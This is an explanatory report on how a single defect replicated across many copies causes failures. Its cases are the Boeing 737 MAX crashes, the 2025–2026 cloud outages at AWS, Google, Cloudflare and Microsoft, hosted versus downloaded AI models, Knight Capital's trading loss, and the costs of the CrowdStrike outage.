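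The design relied on the pilots as the backup. Boeing assumed they would recognise a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency in which the stabiliser moves by itself, and respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could not find any record of telling the FAA.

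Boeing's tests understated what pilots would have to deal with. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested a false MCAS activation together with the other alarms that a bad sensor causes. These include alerts for conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and a loud shaking of the control column that warns of a stall.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the larger version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the larger version. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

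Boeing says it told the FAA about MCAS many times and FAA staff saw the enlarged version during test flights. An international panel of aviation regulators found that FAA groups that did not work together had received the information in fragments. Both accounts can be true, but minutes from 2013 show that Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.

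### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a reconditioned one. According to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, Indonesian investigators later found that a sensor on the aircraft was miscalibrated and that Lion Air's maintenance crews had missed the error.

MCAS began pushing the nose down on the next flight, to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening. He told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser's movements or the switches.

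The next day's crew therefore did not know what had saved the previous flight. MCAS activated more than 20 times while they tried to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Another shared defect had helped to hide the bad sensor. Every 737 MAX should have alerted the crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing had mistakenly made the alert work only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display, fewer than 20% of the fleet. Boeing maintained that pilots did not need the alert to fly safely. But according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators pointed out that without the alert the crew could not report the disagreement, and that such a report might have led the mechanics to the sensor.

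### Fifteen more crashes

On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It warned pilots that a false reading could cause the aircraft to push its nose down repeatedly, and told them to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA left out the name MCAS, which had been in a draft, because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that this left pilots without a clear idea of what the system did, and that the directive's list of symptoms was too broad to help them identify the problem. Boeing described MCAS to the airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information.

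In early December the FAA estimated that, if Boeing did not change MCAS, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 more fatal accidents over its life, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The estimate already accounted for the emergency directive. The House committee made the estimate public a year later, FlightGlobal reported.

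Marco News puts the life of the fleet at about 45 years, and the House committee puts it at 30. Both figures may be right if 30 years is the life of one aircraft and 45 is the time until the last one retires. Either way, the estimate implied a fatal crash every two or three years once the fleet was large.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019 and thought the directive would keep the risk acceptable until then. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner (*‘Clear from the beginning’*) that the unsafe condition had been clear from the start, but that such analyses often exaggerate the danger. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them to do certain things.

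Grounding the whole fleet may have seemed excessive, because the chance of another crash before the repair was about 2.5% by a rough calculation. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 accidents means one per roughly 9,400 aircraft-years. But only a few hundred 737 MAXs were flying in the winter of 2018. If an average of 400 were in service for the seven months until July, they would have accumulated about 230 aircraft-years, or about 2.5% of 9,400.

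The second crash makes the estimate look much too low. Between the accidents the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387, accumulating about 113 aircraft-years in 132 days. By the FAA's figures, the chance of a crash in that time was only about 1.2%. The FAA may have been unlucky, but it had also assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. The National Transportation Safety Board examined three flights with false activations. Two crashed, and the third had an extra pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are a very small sample, but two crashes among them would be unlikely if only 1% of crews failed to respond correctly.

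The estimated number of crashes depends heavily on this assumption. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the estimate would rise from 15.4 to 154. The FAA's calculation and Boeing's design both depended on a pilot reaction that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

In 2022 a panel of the National Academies of Sciences made 13 recommendations for improving the method behind the estimate, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel.

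### Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the grounding

On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the company might finish its changes to MCAS in about six weeks. Fifteen weeks later the changes were still not ready, and Boeing had delivered more aircraft with the old software.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The aircraft had no known technical problems, but soon after takeoff its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

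The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the directive instructed. But they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from bringing the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They turned the power on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time. The crew had left the engines at takeoff power, which let the speed build up, and investigators disagree about how much this contributed to the crash.

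The two sensors probably went wrong for unrelated reasons. Lion Air's was miscalibrated. American investigators thought a bird had most likely hit the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor, but Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. If the Ethiopian investigators were right, some other 737 MAXs may have had the same faults, and the triggers would have been less independent than they seemed.

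China grounded the aircraft the next day, and other countries quickly followed. The FAA was the last to act, on 13 March. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* reports that the agency had finished a new risk analysis the day before, while investigators worked overnight on satellite data that might confirm their suspicions about the Ethiopian crash.

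The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing billions of dollars. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* explains that the redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once in response to a high angle, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA allowed flights again in November 2020, after also requiring a working disagreement alert, some wiring changes and simulator training for pilots. Europe followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

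### Enough time to stop, not enough to repair

These crashes were a replicated failure, in which one design flaw led to separate accidents. The miscalibrated sensor on the aircraft in Indonesia had no effect on the aircraft in Ethiopia, and hundreds of other 737 MAXs flew normally on both days. The two crashes were months apart, while the CrowdStrike outage had no comparable pause after the first few computers crashed.

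The 132 days between the two crashes were long enough to prevent the second by grounding the fleet, but not by repairing the aircraft. The repair took about two years from the first crash. Regulators needed only three days to ground the fleet once they decided to, and they could have done so in November 2018, when they already knew that one bad sensor could make the aircraft very hard to control.

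Separate failures also make it easier to blame local circumstances. Lion Air had a poor safety record, its mechanics had installed a bad part, and its crew had struggled with an emergency for which a procedure existed. In February 2019 FAA officials described the accident to the House committee's leaders as a "one-off". If 50 aircraft had gone into a dive on the same morning, nobody would have thought the main problem was one airline's maintenance. With a single crash, investigators had to infer from the design that other aircraft were at risk. The local mistakes were real, and they gave Boeing and the FAA a reason to expect that there would not be another crash.

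### The Airbus recall of 2025

Airbus later had to make a similar decision about a much larger fleet. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, and several passengers went to hospital, but nobody died.

Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers on A320-family aircraft when it ran a recent version of the software. On 28 November it announced a recall of about 6,000 of these aircraft, more than half of those in service, and the European regulator issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to fix each aircraft before it could carry passengers again. Most needed a software rollback, which took two or three hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

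Airbus took 29 days to order the recall, longer than the nine days the FAA took to issue its directive in 2018. But Airbus removed the defect rather than asking pilots to cope with it, as the FAA had done.

Airbus also had a much easier choice because it could repair most of the fleet over a weekend by returning to an earlier version of the software that worked. Boeing had no earlier version of the 737 MAX to return to. It had added MCAS to meet the handling rules, so it could not switch the system off and keep the aircraft certified. Grounding the fleet would have taken it out of service for months on the evidence of one crash. The FAA might well have acted sooner if the fix had taken three hours per aircraft.

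Unlike a bad sensor, the A320's trigger could also affect many aircraft at once, because a strong solar storm can expose aircraft over a large part of the world to extra radiation within a few hours. Most would probably have flown on without trouble, since the radiation has to corrupt particular data at a particular moment. But several could have failed on the same day, before anyone had time to learn from the first failure.

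## An outage of one service and a failure of many copies

Airlines had to repair each A320 separately because each aircraft carried its own copy of the faulty software. But if a shop's website goes down because its cloud provider (a company that rents out computers and software over the internet) has failed, the shop has nothing to repair. Its own program still works, and the website returns once the provider fixes the problem.

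In a central outage, one thing breaks, its owner can usually reach it, and repairing it restores service for everyone. In a replicated failure, many copies break. They may be on customers' own machines, and someone may have to go to each one to repair it, as after the CrowdStrike update.

Customers can barely tell an outage of one service from a failure of many copies, because a service that has stopped answering looks the same whatever stopped it. Three large outages in 2025 looked similar from outside, but only one began when a single component failed.

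### One empty record: AWS, October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage at Amazon's cloud business on 19 and 20 October to one empty record in DNS, the internet's address system. The record should have held the address of DynamoDB, a database in Northern Virginia that many customers and many other AWS services use.

DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change whenever AWS adds or loses machines, so AWS had automated their upkeep. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran each copy in a separate group of data centres so that the others could carry on if one failed.

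Shortly before midnight, Pacific time, one Enactor was working unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it then had to retry several records. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main record and, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one. At the same moment the second Enactor was deleting very old plans. It deleted the one the slow Enactor had just applied, which removed every address from the record.

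Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The deletion prevented the automation from applying further plans, so people had to restore the record by hand.

Programs could no longer find DynamoDB, so they could not open new connections to it. The messaging app Signal stopped working for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), although the copies on people's phones had no defect. Once AWS restored the record, customers could connect to the database again within about 15 minutes, as their computers discarded the old answer.

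This is close to a pure central outage, except that other regions had presumably been running software with the same defect, since AWS afterwards switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. The timing that triggered the defect had occurred in only one region.

### The same crash in every region: Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud runs a program called Service Control in each of its regions. It checks that each customer request is authorized and within the customer's quota, the amount of use Google allows. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a company that depends on Google Cloud, reprints Google's full report on how this program failed.

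On 29 May Google began adding a new quota check to Service Control, region by region. The new code ran only if it encountered a certain kind of policy record, and none existed yet, so the gradual release did not test it. On 12 June an automated update added a policy record with blank fields, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. In each region Service Control read the record, tried to use a missing value and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

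This was also a replicated failure, and the sequence was very similar to CrowdStrike's. Each copy of Service Control crashed on its own once the record arrived, so repairing the copy in Iowa would not have fixed the one in London.

But Google ran all the copies and had built a "red button" that could turn off the new check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had pressed the button in every region within 40. CrowdStrike also replaced its file fairly quickly, but it could not reach many of the machines that had already crashed.

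Google's customers could only wait. *Incident Review* (2025), by the software company GitLab, records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption. For about the first hour, customers had no notice from Google Cloud because the outage had also taken down the page where it posts notices.

### A file too large for its reader: Cloudflare, November 2025

Every request on Cloudflare's network goes through a program called the core proxy. One part of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, to use in that estimate. Cloudflare makes a new file every few minutes and sends it to all its machines, because bots change their methods quickly.

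On 18 November, as Cloudflare (2025) explained that day, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate rows. The proxy had set aside memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the proxy stopped with an error. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would not take 60 features past 200, so one of these figures must be loose.)

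At first the change had reached only part of the database, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again. This looked more like an attack than a software fault, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down too by coincidence. The engineers took more than two hours to become confident that the file was the cause.

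The repair was fast. At 14:24 UTC the engineers stopped making new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an older file to the whole network. They then restarted the proxies. The machines had stayed up when the proxy failed, so the good file could reach them through the same channel that had spread the bad one.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of the proxy at the time. The old version returned no errors when it received the same file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away real visitors. Running two versions did not keep either half of the network safe, although the problems differed.

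For an online shop that used Cloudflare, this was a central outage, in which one supplier failed and later recovered. Inside Cloudflare, the same program had failed separately on many machines, which explains how a network with so many machines in so many places could go down. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it would check a user's.

### A slow repair within reach: Microsoft, November 2026

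A company that can reach all its copies cannot always repair them within minutes of finding the cause, although the Google and Cloudflare cases suggest it can. In Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026, Microsoft ran all the faulty servers, but Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

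The servers were gateways, which receive users' connections and pass them on. Microsoft had begun installing a defective fix on them in July. Under heavy load, tasks inside each server queued for the same resource until the server stopped responding. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that load tests missed this because they mostly used machines with fewer processor cores, where the queues were less severe.

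Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: some gateways were out of service for maintenance, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the remaining gateways, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and servers without the defect would have handled it. As some servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to others, which then stopped too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but did not.

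The outage spread somewhat like AT&T's collapse in 1990, through a mechanism meant to keep the service running. Each failure left more work for the remaining servers, which could not handle it because of the shared defect. Unlike AT&T's switches, the gateways did not disrupt each other with messages.

Google had its switch ready and Cloudflare had an old file that worked, but Microsoft's defect was months old. The company's normal rollback tools could not remove it quickly, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service. The engineers worked through the servers in large groups, and the first part of the capacity had the old code back 15 hours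 after the outage began. To repair its copies quickly, a company needs access to them and a working version that it can restore without much preparation.

### Everyone comes back at once

In all four outages, service returned to normal well after the main repair was in place. The table gives both times, counted from the start of the disruption.

| Outage | What broke | Main repair in place | Disruption over |
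|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | One DNS record | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | One program, in every region | 40 min | 3 h |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | One program, on machines across the network | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Most of the gateway servers | 15 h, for part of the capacity | 23 h 50 min |

Part of the delay comes from clearing the requests that piled up during the outage. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If it is down for an hour and every request waits, the backlog reaches 800 × 3,600 = 2.88 million. Once the service returns, new requests take up 800 of its 1,000 slots each second, so it can clear only 200 old ones a second and needs four hours to catch up. If normal traffic were 50% of capacity, catching up would take one hour, and at 90% it would take nine. The size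 of a real backlog also depends on how many people give up and how many resend their requests.

Time limits can make the backlog permanent. In the same example, a new request waits 48 minutes in the queue. If the senders' programs time out after 30 seconds and retry, the service spends nearly all its time answering requests that nobody is waiting for, and the retries keep the queue full.

Something like this happened at AWS after DynamoDB came back. AWS rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. Before its management system can start a new one on a server, it must hold a current lease on that server, which is a short-lived record of control. Many leases had expired over the previous two and a half hours. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse,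 and its engineers had no procedure for it. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back an hour and a quarter later.

That moved the backlog to the next system, which connects new virtual computers to the network. Automatic health checks then flagged running machines as faulty because they were not yet connected, and took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch off this automatic removal as well. Virtual computers that customers had started before the outage ran normally throughout.

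Identical copies are especially prone to this kind of overload because they do the same thing at the same moment. When Google's copies of Service Control restarted in Iowa, they all sent requests to the same database at once. Google (2025) says that most regions recovered within two hours, but Iowa took much longer. The usual protection, which Google had not built into Service Control, is randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and doubles the range of possible waits after each failure. If 10,000 programs restart together, the database receives 10,000 requests in one second, but if the requests are spread randomly over 100 seconds, it receives about 100 a second.

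After the repair, Cloudflare's customers all tried to log in at once and overwhelmed its control panel for about 50 minutes. At Microsoft, waiting traffic overloaded the restored servers, and some of them stopped responding again.

Overload can also happen at the start of an outage, when programs move elsewhere. On 20 October 2026, a broken power cable shut down one of Google Cloud's three zones in London. According to Google Cloud (2026), customers' programs moved to the neighbouring zones and used up their spare capacity, which caused errors across the region. Once the power was back, engineers waited for the storage systems to recover and then let traffic return gradually.

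Even this physical outage involved a replicated fault. The emergency generators failed to start because their controller measured voltage on a line that was live but disconnected, and registered the building as having power. The standby controller ran the same logic, used the same sensors and made the same error.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A developer can offer an AI model as a hosted service, running it in data centres that the developer controls. Customers' software sends text to the model over the internet and receives its replies. Or the developer can publish the model's weights, and anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model.

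A popular hosted model runs as many copies on many machines, so a flaw in its weights is a replicated fault inside one company, like Cloudflare's oversized file. The developer can change the weights, change the standing instructions that go with every request, put a filter in front of the model or switch it off, all without customers having to install anything. If several cloud companies host the same model, the developer has to coordinate with each of them, but this is still far less work than making thousands of separate repairs.

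Withdrawing a model stops everything that depends on it, so the developer ends a replicated failure by causing a central outage. The developer will probably act quickly if the flaw is obviously dangerous but hesitate if it is rare or disputed, much as the FAA hesitated to ground the 737 MAX after a single crash.

Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do little more than publish a corrected version and a warning. It cannot delete the old copies or make anyone replace them, and it may not know who has them. CrowdStrike, by contrast, had a list of customers and a direct channel into their machines. Many users also train downloaded weights further, and correcting the original does not fix their versions. Each of these users would have to repeat the extra training on the new weights. This is closer to the year 2000 repairs, in which every owner had to find and fix their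 own programs.

Downloaded models keep working during an outage at the developer. One bad update also cannot break them all, because their owners install new versions at different times or never. They are more exposed, however, to a flaw that an outsider can trigger. If someone discovers a prompt that makes a model misbehave, the developer of a hosted model can block the prompt for everyone, while downloaded copies of the old weights remain vulnerable for as long as people run them.

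Whether a model's weights can be replaced in one place depends on who controls the machines running it, rather than on whether the weights have been published. A company that runs downloaded weights as a service for thousands of customers can replace them in one place, just as the original developer could.

### When a hosted model stops answering

On 27 February 2026, customers of Google Cloud began getting errors from its hosted Gemini models. Google Cloud listed seven affected models, from several generations and with different weights. The fault was in a safety filter they all relied on, not in the models themselves. A change to the filter's settings allowed certain requests to disrupt it and reduce its capacity. Engineers undid the change and added capacity, and the outage ended after 1 hour and 58 minutes.

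A business that kept an older Gemini model as a backup would have gained little, because the backup used the same filter. Customers who had paid for reserved capacity also got errors, though most of their errors stopped 20 minutes before other customers' did.

The outage also reached products built on Gemini, including a tool for making customer-service chatbots, another that assists call-centre staff, and the AI agent in Google Cloud's own customer support. How much such an outage hurts a business depends on how the business uses the model. If the model only suggests replies to call-centre staff, they can write their own for two hours. If it answers customers directly, calls go unanswered or pass to staff, and a company that has cut staff because of the model may not have enough. An agent that stops halfway through a task can also leave errors behind, such as a charge on a customer's card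 with no matching order.

A contract with a second developer protects a business against an outage better than a second model from the same developer. But another developer's model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the business has to test it beforehand. The second developer also may not have enough spare capacity. If two developers with equal capacity each run at 70% and one fails, the other would face demand of 140% of its capacity if all the customers moved across. Google's neighbouring zones in London had the same problem.

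Hosted models are now common enough that their outages can count among the large ones. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes a Gemini outage and a series of outages of Anthropic's Claude in August. An AI product can also fail at some tasks while its model still works. *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* (IBTimes UK) reports that during Microsoft's outage in November, the tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's products use Microsoft 365 returned errors. Claude could still answer questions, but many of its attempts to read a user's email or calendar failed.

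## How fast the damage came and what it cost

The time to first failure is how long a defect is in service before it causes a failure. During that time, someone can still find and remove it cheaply. The time to stop the spread runs from the first failure until no more copies fail, and largely determines how many copies fail. The time to repair runs from the first failure until the failed copies work again, and largely determines how much each failure costs.

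| Case | Time to first failure | Time to stop the spread | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 5 months | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
| AT&T, 1990 | 1 month | 9 hours | 1 day |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 17 months | 4½ months, until the US grounding | 2 years |

In all three cases the defect was in service much longer before the first failure than it took to stop the spread afterwards.

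### A simple formula for the loss

These times fit into a rough formula:

loss = (copies reached per minute × minutes until the spread stops × loss per copy) + cost of repair

CrowdStrike's file crashed about 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Nobody has measured the loss per computer, but an estimate of companies' losses gives a rough lower limit. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Dividing that by 8.5 million gives about $635 per computer. If Parametrix is right, the true average must be higher, since many of the computers belonged to organisations whose losses it did not count. At $635 each, the computers that crashed in an average minute cost about $69 million. Parametrix's total already includes extra expenses, so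 adding the cost of repair would count some of it twice.

The rate was probably far above average at the start. Sensors that were already online could fetch the file almost immediately, while others received it only when someone switched the computer on. Suppose that half of the remaining computers received the file every ten minutes. Stopping it after 39 minutes instead of 78 would then have saved only about 6% of the computers that crashed, whereas the constant-rate formula predicts half. Stopping it after five minutes would have saved about 70%. If a fleet receives changes this quickly, a response that takes half an hour may prevent very little of the damage.

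The loss per copy depends heavily on the time to repair. Delta and United are similar in size, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and estimated its loss at more than $500 million, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). United cancelled just over 1,600 and put its covered loss at $113.7 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Both losses come to about $71,000 per cancelled flight. The match is partly luck, because Delta's figure is a public estimate and United's is an insurance claim, but it suggests that Delta lost more mainly because it took longer to recover.

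If each of the 40,000 servers that Delta reset by hand took a technician 15 minutes, the work would take 10,000 hours. With a hundred technicians working at all times, day and night, it would take just over four days.

The formula also treats the loss per copy as fixed, although it rises when many copies fail together. Passengers can use another check-in computer if one crashes, but the airline may be unable to board anyone if they all do. A single crash on an ordinary day would therefore usually cost much less than $635, and half as many crashes on 19 July might have cost less than half as much.

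### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When a computer crashes, its owner loses the work it would have done. The losses can be much larger when a computer keeps following faulty instructions, as they were for the American stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

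Knight's SMARS program, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old function in the program, Power Peg, was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the completed shares, and never tested whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

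In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when an order was complete no longer worked. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades totalling 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

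The harm came from a difference between the servers. The same flag triggered the new code on seven of them and the old code, Power Peg, on the eighth. Installing the new code on all eight would have prevented this failure. While trying to find the fault, Knight's engineers instead removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made the servers match but worsened the failure, because all eight were now running Power Peg.

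Knight had more warning before the failure than time to deal with it afterwards. The market opened at 9:30 a.m., but from about 8:01 an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

A simple automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have reached $2 million in about a second. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in, which would have shown millions of orders leaving for 212 received.

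Knight's trades also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Some of the other investors gained and others lost. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated trading. By then Knight had merged with a competitor.

### What CrowdStrike's failure cost companies

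Parametrix, which sells insurance against failures of online services, published its estimate five days after the CrowdStrike outage, before most companies could have added up their losses. It used its continuous monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses and its records of earlier outages to model what each industry had lost. The figure is an informed estimate, not a sum taken from companies' accounts.

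According to Parametrix, the outage affected 125 Fortune 500 companies and cost them an estimated $5.4 billion. Its press release gives the average loss as $44 million "per Fortune 500 company", which is misleading because the average across all 500 would be only about $11 million. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* correctly describes the average, $43.6 million, as the loss per affected company. Axios also reports that CrowdStrike had 298 customers in the Fortune 500, so more than half of them either escaped serious disruption or had losses that Parametrix did not detect.

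The losses varied greatly between industries. Parametrix estimated them at $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for banking and $860 million for six airlines. Manufacturing had by far the largest revenue but lost only $36 million. Most software companies were largely unaffected because they run mainly on Linux. Axios quotes Parametrix as saying that if they had been hit harder, everyone who depends on their services would have had more trouble.

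The figure for airlines looks about right. Delta and United together account for about $614 million, which leaves $246 million for the other four. In August 2024, after Parametrix had published its estimate, Delta told investors that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent $170 million on compensation and recovery, but had saved $50 million on fuel. The agreement is some evidence that Parametrix's method worked, at least for this industry. But Delta was preparing a claim against CrowdStrike, which gave it a reason to estimate its losses generously.

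The worldwide total was probably much larger than $5.4 billion. Parametrix counted only Fortune 500 companies, which excludes most businesses abroad and all small ones. It also left out the losses of companies whose own computers worked but whose suppliers' did not, which Cappelletti (2024) calls ripple effects in *CrowdStrike Disruption*. However, some sales were only delayed. If a shopper who could not pay on Friday came back on Monday, a model that counts only Friday's missing revenue would overstate the shop's loss.

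CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in 11 days, cutting its market value by $25 billion, according to Newsmax (2026). This was the largest dollar figure connected with the outage, but it does not belong in the same total as the other losses, because it reflects what investors feared CrowdStrike would lose in future business and lawsuits, and the share price later recovered.

### Disrupted hospitals

Parametrix's figure for healthcare does not show what happened to patients. Tully and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of disrupted care in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, published in JAMA Network Open. They scanned hospitals' internet addresses before, during and after the outage to see which services responded. Of 2,232 American hospitals, 759 (34%) had at least one service that stopped responding.

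The researchers counted 1,098 interrupted services and judged that 239 of them (22%) directly concerned patients. These included systems for viewing health records and medical images and for monitoring unborn babies. Most of the services were back within six hours.

The scans could have missed many failures because they reached only services visible from the internet. A hospital could have lost every computer on its wards without the researchers noticing. The scans could also have counted interruptions that CrowdStrike's update did not cause, since they do not show why a service stopped. Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time, and CrowdStrike rejected the study partly because the researchers had not checked whether the affected systems ran its software. The timing still makes the update the likely cause of many of the interruptions.

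The researchers also lacked patients' records, so they could not tell whether anyone received treatment late, became sicker or died because of the outage. A hospital that lost access to its electronic records might have managed safely on paper for a few hours. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare how quickly affected and unaffected hospitals treated patients with urgent conditions, such as strokes, on that day and in the weeks before. Even then, an outage of a few hours might have harmed some patients without producing a difference large enough to detect.

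### AT&T and Boeing count their own losses

The student paper on AT&T's 1990 collapse puts the company's loss at more than $60 million in unconnected calls, roughly $150 million in today's money. That is a little under a dollar for each of the 65 million calls that failed. Some of those calls were redials, so the loss per intended conversation was higher. The figure covers only what AT&T would have earned. Hotels, airlines and other businesses that took bookings by telephone also lost money, but the paper gives no estimate for them.

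Boeing's figure is much larger. In January 2020, with the 737 MAX still grounded, the company put its costs at $18.6 billion. This included $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines, $6.3 billion in higher costs for building the aircraft, and about $4 billion that it expected to spend while production was stopped or unusually slow.

The $18.6 billion cost comes to about $24 million per affected aircraft, counting the 387 in service when regulators grounded the fleet and about 400 more that Boeing had built but could not deliver. For the 387 alone, it comes to about $48 million each. Most of the cost came from how long the repair took.

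Boeing's estimate leaves out lost orders and airline losses it did not compensate. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of misleading the FAA. This included a $243.6 million fine, $500 million for the families of the 346 people killed, and $1.77 billion for airlines, some of which Boeing had already counted.

### Why insurers paid so little

Boeing paid most of its own costs, but CrowdStrike's customers had to pay most of the costs of CrowdStrike's error. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10 to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. According to a Bloomberg article in Fortune, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expected insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk analysts at CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion.

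Fitch, a credit rating agency, gave a much higher preliminary estimate of insured losses worldwide, which Cappelletti takes to mean $5 billion to $9 billion. A total that high would mean that insured losses outside the Fortune 500 were several times those within it. That seems unlikely, since smaller companies also had deductibles and gaps in their policies.

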